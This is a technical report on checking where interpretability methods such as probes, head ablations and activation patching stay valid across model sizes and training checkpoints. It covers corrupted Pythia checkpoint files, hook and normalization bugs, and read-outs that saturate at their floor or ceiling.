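# Measuring where interpretability methods remain valid across model sizes and training checkpoints

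## What validity range means for an interpretability measurement

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. Developers design a language model's training process, but training itself sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers it uses to predict the next word in a text. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for recovering this algorithm: researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test those proposals.

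An interpretability researcher might train a small classifier on a model's internal values and report 92% accuracy, or switch off one component and report how much less probable the right answer became. In this report, an instrument is the complete procedure behind such a measurement: the classifier or intervention, the place in the model where it acts, the number used to express the result (the read-out), and the control used for comparison. A cell is one combination of model size, training checkpoint and task in which someone takes a measurement. An instrument's validity range is the set of cells in which it passes stated checks.

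Researchers want findings that hold for more than one model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, that most studies of circuits (groups of components that jointly produce a behaviour) examine a single model, and often a single checkpoint. Someone who finds a circuit in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small typically does not know whether it exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium or at an earlier point in training. Repeating the measurement there can mislead, because a method that works on one model or checkpoint can fail on another and still return a plausible number. Mechanistic Validity, an unsigned website on standards of evidence in the field, draws a comparison with pharmacology, where researchers validate an assay before interpreting its results because a failed assay also produces numbers.

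### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention module moves information between token positions through several attention heads, which run in parallel and each have their own way of weighting earlier tokens. The MLP then transforms the information at each position separately.

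Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module has added its output but before the MLP has. At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting values plus everything that earlier components added, so researchers can run experiments that subtract one contribution or add a new one. The values the model computes for a particular input are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

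After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The logit margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If only two answers are possible, a margin of $m$ gives the right answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one step of training. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should treat every model as a snapshot of a process, and a series of checkpoints lets them do so.

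### Probing, ablation, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on a model's activations to predict a variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information that predicts the variable, but not that the model uses that information.

Researchers study what information a model uses by intervening on its activations. In an ablation, they remove or replace some of the activations, for example by setting the output of one attention head to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measure how the model's output changes. Activation patching replaces activations more selectively. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and measure how far the second output moves towards the first. If the answer flips,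 the copied activation carried information that affected the answer.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, and they caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways. They also note that an intervention that steers one model may not work on another model or in another setting.

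### Terms from measurement science

Other sciences have long had standard terms for where an instrument can be trusted. The standard reference is the *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012) by the JCGM, a joint committee of eight international organisations, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). Between April and July 2026, national bodies voted on a draft of the next edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which keeps entries for measuring interval, resolution, dead band, drift and calibration. A kitchen scale can illustrate these terms.

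JCGM defines a measuring interval as the set of values that an instrument can measure with a specified uncertainty under defined conditions. If a scale is rated for 20 g to 5 kg on a level worktop, it will still display a weight on thick carpet, but the rating no longer applies. SLB, an oilfield-services company, similarly notes in its glossary that an instrument may still provide measurements outside its *measurement range*, but their error is not well defined. For a probe, the conditions include the model, the checkpoint and the task. A probing procedure that worked on a model of one billion parameters will also return an accuracy for a model of 70 million, but the accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the procedure still works. A validity range is therefore a set of cells, not just an interval of values.

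**Saturation** is the state in which a read-out hardly changes although the quantity behind it does. If the scale displays 5,000 g for anything heavier than 5 kg, a 6 kg pumpkin and a 9 kg pumpkin give the same reading. JCGM's metrology vocabulary has no entry for saturation or dynamic range. Its closest terms are the dead band, defined as the widest interval through which a quantity can change without a detectable change in the indication, and the indication interval, which runs between the extreme values an instrument can show. In interpretability, those extremes are the floor and ceiling of a read-out.

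If a model is choosing between two answers and an ablation cuts its logit margin from 10 to 6, the model has lost a good part of its preference for the right answer. But its probability for that answer falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9975, and its accuracy does not change.

Probe scores need a stricter floor and ceiling than 0% and 100%. The floor is the accuracy possible from simple inputs, the ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the full input, and the headroom is the difference between them. If a word's identity alone predicts its grammatical number 94% of the time and the whole sentence allows 96%, the headroom is two percentage points, and a probe score of 95% is little evidence about the layer the probe reads.

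JCGM defines resolution as the smallest change in a quantity that causes a perceptible change in the indication. It can depend on noise and on the value of the quantity itself. A scale that displays whole grams appears to resolve one gram, but next to a running dishwasher its reading may wander by three grams with nothing on the pan, so it can't reliably detect a pinch of salt. Those three grams are the scale's noise floor, the typical size of the effect an instrument shows when nothing relevant has changed.

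A probe tested on 200 examples has an accuracy measured in steps of half a percentage point. Near 80% accuracy, however, the standard error from the choice of examples alone is about 2.8 points, so a one-point difference between two such tests could easily be noise. For interventions, researchers can estimate the noise by repeating the procedure on random directions or components that match the tested one in relevant respects. The resulting effect sizes form a null distribution. Resolution here is the smallest effect distinguishable from the instrument's noise in a given cell, and dynamic range is the span from that effect up to the point of saturation.

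As a scale's sensor ages, the scale may come to read 507 g for a 500 g bag of flour. JCGM uses the term instrumental drift only for changes like this, which come from the instrument and not from the quantity it measures. Something similar can happen when a researcher trains a probe at one checkpoint and applies it unchanged to later ones. The model may still represent grammatical number equally well but along a different direction, so the probe's score falls even though the information is still there. The analogy is loose, because the probe's weights stay the same while the model's representation space changes, but in both cases the reading changes when the measured quantity has not.

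**Calibration.** JCGM describes calibration as two steps: establishing how indications relate to known values, then using that relation to get a result from an indication. A cook can calibrate a kitchen scale by putting known weights of 100 g, 500 g and 1 kg on it, writing down the readings, and using the list to convert later readings into grams. In machine learning, "calibration" often means instead that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Interpretability researchers have no reference weights for "information about grammatical number", so they have to construct cases with known answers. For instance, they can insert a signal of known strength into activations and see what score the probe gives.

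Repeating a measurement is not enough to show that it is valid. A scale with a spoon left on the pan gives the same wrong weight every time, and a probe can likewise give consistent results while measuring the wrong variable.

### Valid, out of range, unresolved

For practical use a researcher needs a definition that can be run on a cell and returns an answer. A cell lies inside the validity range of an instrument if four conditions hold there:

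1. The intervention did what it claims. If the procedure should erase a direction, the direction is absent from the activations afterwards. For a probe, which changes nothing in the model, the condition is that it read the layer and token position that the researcher intended.
2. The read-out can move. It sits far enough from its floor or ceiling to register a change in the direction that the researcher expects.
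3. The instrument detects a positive control, a case in which the effect is known to exist.
4. The effect sought exceeds the resolution in that cell.

The fourth condition is needed even when the third holds, because positive controls often have large effects and the effect of interest may be small. This condition also makes validity depend on what the measurement is for, as in chemistry. The *working interval* defined by IUPAC, the international union of chemists, covers the values for which results have acceptable uncertainty, and what counts as acceptable varies with the use. JCGM makes a related point about validation, using the example of a procedure that ordinarily measures nitrogen in water. A laboratory may also validate it for human serum. Success in water does not show that the procedure works in serum, just as success at the last checkpoint of a large model does not show that an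 interpretability method works at an early checkpoint of a small one.

A cell is valid if it meets all four conditions. It is out of range if the intervention, the read-out or the positive control fails. It is unresolved if those three succeed but the effect sought is too small for the instrument to separate from noise, or if one of the checks is inconclusive. A cell that nobody has checked has no verdict.

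More data can resolve an unresolved cell, although halving the sampling noise takes about four times as many independent examples. If a cell is out of range because accuracy is stuck at its floor, more prompts won't help, and the researcher has to change the instrument. Replacing accuracy with the logit margin may be enough, but this creates a new instrument with its own validity range.

The verdicts also distinguish "no effect found" from "no effect could have been found", which look identical in a table of results. Suppose a researcher ablates one attention head at two checkpoints and accuracy changes by zero points at each. At the early checkpoint, the model answers a two-choice question correctly 50% of the time, which is chance, so the result would have been zero whether or not the head contributed anything. At the later checkpoint, the model scores 80%. Ablating a head that earlier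 work has shown to matter lowers accuracy by 15 points, while ablating randomly chosen heads of similar size shifts it by a point at most. The zero at this checkpoint therefore indicates that removing the head lowers accuracy by not much more than a point, if at all.

Mistaking a change in a measurement's validity for a change in the model gives a false history of training. If an attention head's measured effect on accuracy is zero at early checkpoints and then rises, the head may have begun to matter at that step, or it may have mattered all along and accuracy only then rose above its floor. A sudden rise can also be real. Biderman and colleagues cite the finding that induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text, form abruptly early in training. Comparisons between models raise the same problem. Mechanistic Validity points out that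 a lower score in one of two models may mean that the mechanism is weaker there, or that the instrument is measuring something different.

### Model families with public checkpoints

Checking an interpretability method across model sizes and checkpoints requires models whose developers have published more than the final weights. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia family in 2023. Its main models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order. Each comes with 154 checkpoints, closely spaced at the start of training. A researcher can therefore vary size or training step while holding the data constant. Biderman and colleagues cite work of this kind by Tigges and colleagues (2024) on how consistent circuits are across checkpoints and model sizes. The Allen Institute for AI has published a second family, OLMo, since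 2024, with training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. OLMo generations differ in both data and design, so a comparison between them changes several things at once.

Such model families let researchers test claims that have so far been only impressions. One online commentator holds that interpretability works best between a lower and an upper bound of capability, but labels this a personal opinion that the field may not share. On this view, models below roughly the level of GPT-2 are so primitive that researchers' intuitions about them fail, and lessons from them may not carry over to larger models. Above some higher level, the work takes more time, computing power and infrastructure. Wider models can also hold far more distinct features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

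The opinion is plausible, but it combines separate claims about cost, whether small-model findings carry over to large models, and whether the methods are valid. An expensive measurement can still be valid, and so can a measurement of a small model whose mechanisms never appear in a large one. The valid range may also differ between methods, since a probe and an ablation may fail at different model sizes or training steps. Researchers can look for a lower bound directly in Pythia's smallest models and earliest checkpoints. An upper bound is harder to study because Pythia stops at 12 billion parameters and the developers of the most capable current models do not publish their weights.

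## Checking checkpoints, tensors and hooks before measuring

A researcher has to confirm that the weights come from the stated model and training step before checking that an instrument reads or changes the right part of the model. Mistakes in the weights or the measuring code rarely crash a program. The checks below take little work compared with the experiments that depend on them. Researchers found each of the main failures in public files or working code.

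### Hash the weights of every checkpoint

According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia 6.9b*, the model-sharing website Hugging Face hosts the 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model as branches (named versions of one repository). A label such as "step1000" is therefore only a name the uploader gave to a set of files.

A researcher can hash the weights at every checkpoint to see whether two checkpoints labeled with different steps contain the same model. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string that is always the same for identical files and practically never the same for different ones. Comparing file sizes wouldn't reveal a duplicate, because all checkpoints of a model have the same number of weights.

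*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a single-author preprint on six Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, made this check compulsory. Xun used eight checkpoints per model and required all eight to have different hashes. A public copy of Pythia-2.8B failed the check before Xun had taken any measurements on it, so Xun discarded the records made from those files and switched to a version that passed.

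Xun cites two independent accounts of the fault. The first is a report on EleutherAI's GitHub page, dated 6 March 2026, whose title describes the checkpoints as the same from step 0 to step 6300. Pythia has no checkpoint at step 6,300, so the number may be a typo. The second is a blog post of 25 February, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, 2026). William Li wanted to reproduce the model's early training, which required a sound copy of step 0, and compared five generations of uploads. The two oldest had no noticeable problem. In the third, every checkpoint was a copy of the final checkpoint from the older generations. In the fourth and fifth, the model trained on the deduplicated dataset was sound, but the model trained on the standard dataset was not.

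The fifth generation, in the repository "pythia-2.8b", had two different faults. Its weights were stored both as one large file and as several smaller files, called shards. The large file held the same weights under every step label, and these were nearly identical to the weights of the finished deduplicated model. The shards changed from step to step, but each step's shards were exact copies of the deduplicated model's weights at that step.

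Suppose a researcher trains a probe for grammatical number at each checkpoint. With the large files, the score at "step 0" equals the final score, so the model seems to represent grammatical number before any training. With the shards, the curve rises normally but belongs to the wrong model. Comparing the standard and deduplicated models would then show exactly zero difference, and the researcher might conclude that deduplication has no effect.

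No single test finds both faults:

| Check | Large file, same weights at every step | Shards, copied from the deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| The file has the right size and loads | misses it | misses it |
| Prediction loss at step 0 is that of an untrained model | finds it | misses it |
| Hashes differ between steps | finds it | misses it |
| Hashes differ from the deduplicated model at the same step | misses it | finds it |

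The loss check works because an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so with about 50,000 tokens its average loss should be near ln(50,000), or 10.8. The shape of a probe curve is much weaker evidence of whether the weights are sound. Xun's probes scored close to the maximum from step 1,000 onwards on sound weights, so a flat curve can occur without any fault.

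Hashes identify only exact copies. Li matched the large file to the finished deduplicated model by flattening each one's weights into a single vector and computing the cosine similarity, which was above 0.99. This comparison works only late in training. In the older, sound generation, the similarity between the standard and deduplicated models was 0.993 at step 1,000 and 0.43 at the last step.

File hashes can also differ when the weights are the same. Pythia Paths, an unsigned note on the suite's release history, compares two branches of the deduplicated 70-million-parameter model that should both hold the final checkpoint. Their hashes match in one file format and differ in the other, perhaps because of a later conversion. A test that only checks for different file hashes could pass two copies of the same weights. Hashing the loaded weights, in a fixed order and number format, is safer.

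Other Pythia models besides the 2.8B have had misleading labels. Pythia Paths also records that, until late February 2026, the repositories for the standard 14- and 31-million-parameter models held models trained on deduplicated data. A published study of random seeds had used those two models as its seed 0 and compared them with standard models, so it varied the training data along with the seed. In an early release of three other sizes, EleutherAI had doubled the step labels to make the amount of training text comparable, so "step1000" meant step 500. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined models released as versions of Pythia-160M with different starting weights, and found that the weights it compared differed from Pythia-160M's at step 0 but were identical to them at step 1.

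*Learning to Read Out* (2026) rejected the Amber models for a study of early training, partly because their checkpoints are numbered 0 to 359 instead of by training step.

A hash identifies a model's weights but not the data they were trained on. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left Pythia-2.8B out of its results because of a possible mismatch between the checkpoints and the order of the training data. Li later tested whether EleutherAI had trained the deduplicated 2.8B model on the standard dataset by mistake. Starting from the published step 0, Li continued training on each dataset and measured how close the resulting weights were to the published ones. Training on the standard dataset came closer in every set-up that tried both, though the gap was small (a distance of 2.36 against 2.63 in the best reproduction). The same procedure on the 70-million-parameter model favoured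 the deduplicated dataset, as expected. Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". Until the question is settled, differences between this model and other sizes may partly reflect different training data.

Li adds that EleutherAI was repairing the corrupt files, so two researchers who download "pythia-2.8b" at different times may get different weights. Recording the exact version solves this problem. *ASCENT* (2026), a study of long-context language models, pins the repository version for every model and records a SHA-256 hash for the weight files of most of them. Its programs hash the files again before loading and stop if anything has changed. Researchers can often check for duplicate files without downloading them, because Hugging Face stores the SHA-256 hash of each large file in a small pointer, as in EleutherAI's repository for Pythia-2.8B.

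### Read and write the same tensor

Once the right weights are loaded, the next risk is measuring one quantity and changing another. A probe reads a tensor (an array of numbers) from the model, and an ablation or steering experiment writes one back. Researchers usually do both with hooks, small functions that run whenever a chosen part of the network computes its output. If the two tensors represent different quantities but have the same shape, the software doesn't warn about the mismatch.

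Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ran into this when comparing transformers with Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running state through the text and does not use attention. It is a single-author preprint, and its largest model has 410 million parameters. Jiang wanted the residual stream after each block, where a block is one layer of the stack. A Mamba block returns two tensors, its own new output $m_i$ and the stream $r_i$ from before that output is added. The stream after the block is their sum:

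$$h_i = r_i + m_i$$

A researcher who saves only $r_i$, which the code calls "residual", gets the stream from one block earlier. The relative error is the length of the missing part divided by the length of the true stream:

$$\frac{\lVert r_i-h_i\rVert}{\lVert h_i\rVert}=\frac{\lVert m_i\rVert}{\lVert h_i\rVert}$$

Jiang measured a relative error of 0.31 in the middle layers and more than 0.90 in the first and last layers. At 0.90, the error is nearly as long as the vector the researcher meant to read. A hook tested only on a middle layer could therefore look tolerable but be badly wrong in the last layers, where researchers often make claims about what a model has computed.

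Pythia models use the GPT-NeoX architecture, for which the standard software library can return a list of "hidden states". For a model with 12 blocks, the list has 13 entries, numbered from 0. Entry 0 is the stream before the first block, and entries 1 to 11 are the streams after blocks 1 to 11. The library applies the model's final normalization before returning entry 12, so this entry is a rescaled version of the stream after block 12 and is easy to mistake for the stream itself.

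A probe trained on that entry finds a direction in the normalized tensor. An ablation hook on the last block removes that direction from the tensor before normalization, where it may correspond to something else. One of Jiang's comparisons, at the last layer of a Pythia model, had this fault. Jiang writes that rewording cannot fix it, because the probe and the ablation used different tensors.

Jiang fixes this by sending every reading and edit through one piece of code, which always uses $h_i$. Mamba adds $r_i$ to the block's output afterwards, so to make the stream equal a chosen value $h_i'$, the code has to set the block's output to $m_i' = h_i' - r_i$ rather than to $h_i'$ itself.

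An easy way to check that a hook reads and writes at the same point is to read the stream at a layer, write the same values back and compare the model's logits with those of an untouched run. They should agree up to rounding error. If the values were read from $r_i$ but written to $h_i$, the edit deletes the block's contribution and the logits will normally change. The researcher can also write altered values and read them back at the same point to confirm that the edit was applied.

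### Remove the named component

An ablation can also remove the wrong thing even when it acts on the right layer. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such an error while checking an existing program for switching off attention heads. The main model was GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers per token. The attention module joins the results of its 12 heads into a list $z$ of 768 numbers, then multiplies the list by a matrix $W_O$, the output projection. Leaving out a constant term, the module's output is

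$$a = W_O z = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

where $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of the matrix that multiplies it. Setting $z_h$ to zero removes one term of the sum, which is what "ablating head $h$" should mean.

The program that Huang checked set 64 neighbouring entries of $a$ to zero instead. The matrix has already mixed the heads by that point, so any entry of $a$ can contain something from all 12. The program therefore removes the same 64 of the 768 output values from every head, and the named head keeps its other 704.

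Zeroing one entry of a layer's output $a$ doesn't generally remove one head, because the output projection mixes the heads. For example, if two heads produce 3 and 1, and the output projection returns their sum and difference, then $a = (4, 2)$. Removing the first head would give $(1, -1)$, and removing the second would give $(3, 3)$. Setting the first entry of $a$ to zero gives $(0, 2)$, which matches neither.

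Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to continue with the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word, which can change even when accuracy stays near 0% or 100%. Across heads, the effects measured with the wrong hook and the correct one had a correlation of 0.057, and the two sets of five heads with the largest effects did not overlap. Two random sets of five heads would also not overlap about 84% of the time, so by this measure the wrong hook did no better than chance at finding important heads.

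The result was the same on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, where the correlation was 0.001 and the two top-five lists again shared no heads. Both models belong to one family, and nobody seems to have counted how many published head ablations contain the error. But the error is easy to make, because a hook on the attention module's output is the obvious one to write and it does change the model's answers.

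The correct hook acts on the input to the output projection. Huang's program tests it on a small GPT-2 configuration before each experiment. The tests confirm that all the requested head's values are zero, that the other inputs to the projection are unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. Another test runs the wrong hook and confirms that it changes the logits but not the projection's input, which shows that a change in the logits doesn't prove a hook works. Even with the correct hook, a head's effect means little until the researcher compares it with matched controls.

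### Check that the parts sum to the whole

Some instruments remove nothing. They divide the residual stream into the contributions of its components and ask how much each one adds along a direction of interest, such as a direction associated with refusing a request. Because the stream is a running total, this kind of measurement has a built-in check. If $w_c$ is the contribution of component $c$, $d$ the direction and $h$ the actual stream, then

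$$R = \frac{\sum_c d\cdot w_c}{d\cdot h}$$

should equal 1. The sum has to include the token's starting values along with every head and MLP up to that layer.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) is a single-author account of errors in one research programme on four models of up to 20 billion parameters. One error occurred when the programme calculated which components of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct write to the refusal direction. The ratio $R$ of the components' summed contributions to the whole was 3.05, but the result still passed the programme's automatic test, which only required $R$ to be at least 0.90.

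The cause was the position of a normalization step. Model families such as Llama and Qwen normalize each module's input and add its raw output to the residual stream, while OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 normalize the output before adding it. The calculation had used the raw outputs, which in this model are much larger than the normalized outputs added to the stream.

The normalization is RMSNorm, which divides a list of numbers $x$ by its root mean square:

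$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(x^2)+\varepsilon}}\odot x$$

Here $\gamma$ is a list of learned scaling factors, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The denominator depends on all the heads together, but it is a fixed number for one token in one run. A researcher can therefore calculate the factor $g = \gamma/\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(x^2)+\varepsilon}$ once, from the module's complete output, and multiply each head's contribution by it. The scaled contributions then add up exactly to the normalized output.

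Suppose two heads write $(6, 0)$ and $(0, 8)$, every entry of $\gamma$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible. The combined output is $(6, 8)$, its root mean square is 7.07, and the stream receives $(0.85, 1.13)$. The heads' shares are $(0.85, 0)$ and $(0, 1.13)$. Normalizing each head separately would give $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0, 1.41)$, which add up to the wrong total.

In the same example, setting the first head to zero lowers the root mean square, which raises the second head's contribution from 1.13 to 1.41. In such models, the effect of removing a head therefore doesn't equal the share that the head contributed, even when the hook works correctly.

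Including the factor changed Reblitz-Richardson's $R$ from 3.05 to 0.9999. The MLPs' share of the refusal direction also rose from 0.23 to 0.384, so dividing all the old numbers by 3.05 would have left the proportions wrong.

A lower bound on $R$ detects missing parts of the model. If the corrected calculation left out the MLPs, $R$ would drop to about 0.62 and fail the check. Counting a part twice or skipping a normalization that shrinks the output raises $R$, which a lower bound can't detect, so Reblitz-Richardson now requires a value between 0.90 and 1.10. Errors in opposite directions can still cancel in a single sum, so a stricter version would compare the whole vector, layer by layer. $R$ also becomes unstable where the stream has almost no component along $d$, because the denominator is then close to zero.

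### Automatic tests

The code that scores the model's answers also needs a test. Before training a model with new software, *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) scored OpenAI's released GPT-2 on 10,042 benchmark items and compared the result with an established script's. Without this check, a small difference in scoring could have looked like an effect of training. The paper also compared internal activations, loss, gradients and ten training updates with reference values, because a correct loss doesn't guarantee correct gradients.

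A program can run the following tests before an experiment and stop if any of them fails. They are worth repeating after any change of model family, software version or source of the weights.

1. **Weights.** Record the repository version and file format, and hash the loaded weights. No two training steps should match, and no step should match another model that is supposed to differ at that point.
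2. **Training order.** Measure the prediction loss at every checkpoint used. At step 0 it should be near the logarithm of the vocabulary size.
3. **Reading and writing.** Write each layer's stream back unchanged and confirm that the logits stay the same. Include the first and last layers.
4. **Ablation hook.** Confirm that the named component is zero at the point of the edit and that its neighbours are untouched. Then remove the hook and check that the original output returns.
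5. **Sum of parts.** Require $R$ to lie between 0.90 and 1.10 for every model in the comparison.
6. **Scoring.** Run the scoring code on a public model with a known result, using the same items.

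## Choosing a read-out that is not at its floor or ceiling

A researcher can load the right weights, ablate the right head and still measure an effect of zero because the read-out was already at its floor or ceiling. Accuracy, probability, log-probability and logit margin all summarise the same model output, but they differ in where they stop responding to changes in the model and in what else affects them.

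### How a read-out goes flat

When a model chooses between two answers, the probability of the right one, $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$, changes with the logit margin $m$ with a slope of

$$\frac{dp}{dm}=p(1-p)$$

The slope peaks at 0.25 when $m=0$ and shrinks towards zero on both sides. At $m=6$ it is 0.0025, so a small change in the margin moves the probability about a hundredth as much as at $m=0$.

The natural logarithm of the probability has a slope of $1-p$, so it flattens near $p=1$ but not near $p=0$, where the slope is almost 1. The margin does not flatten at either end. The table shows the effect of an ablation that lowers the margin by two logits from three starting points.

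| Margin | Model's answer | Probability of right answer | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | stays right | 0.998 to 0.982 | −0.002 to −0.018 |
| 1 to −1 | right to wrong | 0.73 to 0.27 | −0.31 to −1.31 |
| −4 to −6 | stays wrong | 0.018 to 0.002 | −4.02 to −6.00 |

Each ablation reduced the model's preference for the right answer by the same amount. But accuracy changed only for the ablation that started from a margin of 1, and log-probability changed most for the one that started from −4.

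Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that the margin is the most natural of these units for a transformer. Apart from the effect of the final normalization, each component's output to the residual stream adds a fixed amount to the margin. A component that raises one logit by 2 may raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components contribute.

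In one patching experiment on GPT-2 Medium, the prompt is "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer, Paris, jumps around layer 15. Its probability jumps around layer 17, where the margin rises only modestly, and its log-probability hardly rises after that. A researcher looking for the layer where Paris becomes the model's answer could therefore pick a different layer with each read-out.

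The same arithmetic can create sudden jumps between model sizes. Suppose a task counts as solved only if all five tokens of an answer are right, and three models of increasing size get each token right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If errors are independent, their scores are 3%, 17% and 59%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported "emergent abilities", which seemed to appear abruptly in larger models, came from scoring rules of this kind. A smoother score on the same outputs often showed gradual improvement. Their argument implies that a jump in accuracy does not prove an ability formed abruptly, though some abilities may still do so.

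### GPT-2 small at 99.5% and at 0%

Huang's study of head ablation includes a task near each end of the accuracy scale. GPT-2 small continued a repeated word list correctly in 99.5% of 200 prompts and answered 0.0% of 200 simple additions correctly. Huang also recorded the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 on the word lists and −7.44 on addition.

An average of −0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.83}$, or about 0.44. The model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the right word can be its first choice with less than half of the probability. At $p=0.44$ the slope of log-probability is 0.56, which is far from flat, even though accuracy had only half a point left to gain. If the average had been −0.002, as in the first row of the table above, log-probability would have been close to useless as well. High accuracy therefore does not show that log-probability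 has saturated, and a researcher has to check the log-probabilities themselves. An average can also hide a group of prompts with probabilities near 1, so the whole distribution is worth plotting.

The ablations confirmed that log-probability could still change. Removing one of the five heads with the largest effects lowered it by an average of 0.41 on prompts that Huang had not used to select the heads. For a typical prompt, this is a fall in probability from 0.44 to 0.29.

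On addition, accuracy could not fall further, whatever Huang removed. Log-probability could still fall, since −7.44 corresponds to a probability of about 0.0006 and log-probability has no lower limit. But a change in log-probability may not reflect a change in the model's ability to add. A model that cannot add may still assign some numbers higher probability than others after an equals sign, and an ablation that disrupts this pattern will change the log-probability of the correct sum.

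Huang's bootstrap confidence interval for the addition score runs from 0.0% to 0.0%. A bootstrap resamples the observed results, and since all 200 were failures, every resample contains only failures. A zero-width interval is therefore a warning that a read-out has reached its floor or ceiling. A common rule of thumb instead puts the upper 95% limit for zero successes in $n$ trials at about $3/n$, which is 1.5% here.

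The result near the ceiling comes from one small model, DistilGPT2, which scored 90.0% on copying. This leaves accuracy more room to change, although it too was at the floor on addition.

### Patching metrics since 2023

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) is an early systematic comparison of read-outs for activation patching, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. Zhang and Nanda patched activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted one.

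In one test, they located factual recall in GPT-2 XL by patching MLP outputs at each token of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and adding up the effects over all layers. The effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by the margin, which they call logit difference. Someone using probability would conclude that the model handles the fact mainly at the last token, but the margin shows much less concentration there.

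Another test shows a floor effect. In the indirect object task, a model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name. After the researchers corrupted the prompt, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so patching in either head could lower it by 0.03 at most. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which required a fall of about 0.027. One head lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability dropped to 0.0005 and they missed both heads. They still detected both when they measured the margin instead of the probability.

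Counting flipped answers loses even more information. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), a study of the same task, the average margin was about 3.5. A patch that halved this margin would lower the probability of the right name relative to the other name from 0.97 to 0.85, but the answer on a typical prompt would not flip. The paper therefore measured the fraction of the margin that a patch removed.

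The choice of read-out does not always matter. *Weight Patching* (2026) scored components in Llama-3.1-8B on one task using both the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution shifts, and the similarity of an internal activation to a reference vector. The two scores gave maps of the important heads and neurons that looked nearly identical, though the maps were compared by eye and neither score depended on one answer's probability being far enough above zero.

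### What moves a read-out besides the answer

Log-probability avoids the floor, but it depends on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the right answer, "Mary", has a logit of 5, the wrong answer, "John", has 3, and an unrelated word has 0. If an ablation raises the unrelated word's logit to 5 and changes nothing else, the log-probability of "Mary" falls from −0.13 to −0.76, but its margin over "John" remains 2. The model has become less likely to answer "Mary", but a researcher studying how it chooses between the two names would wrongly conclude that the ablated component contributes to that choice. A head that raises the logits of all names can also mislead, because it makes "Mary" more likely without favouring it over "John".

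The margin cancels such shared changes and has a different weakness. A patch that damages the whole model can look like a partial success. Researchers often express recovery as

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. Let the margin be 5 on the clean prompt and −5 on the corrupted one. A patch that scrambles the model until every token is equally likely gives a margin of 0, and so $R=0.5$. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive and advise checking the log-probabilities of the two answers separately.

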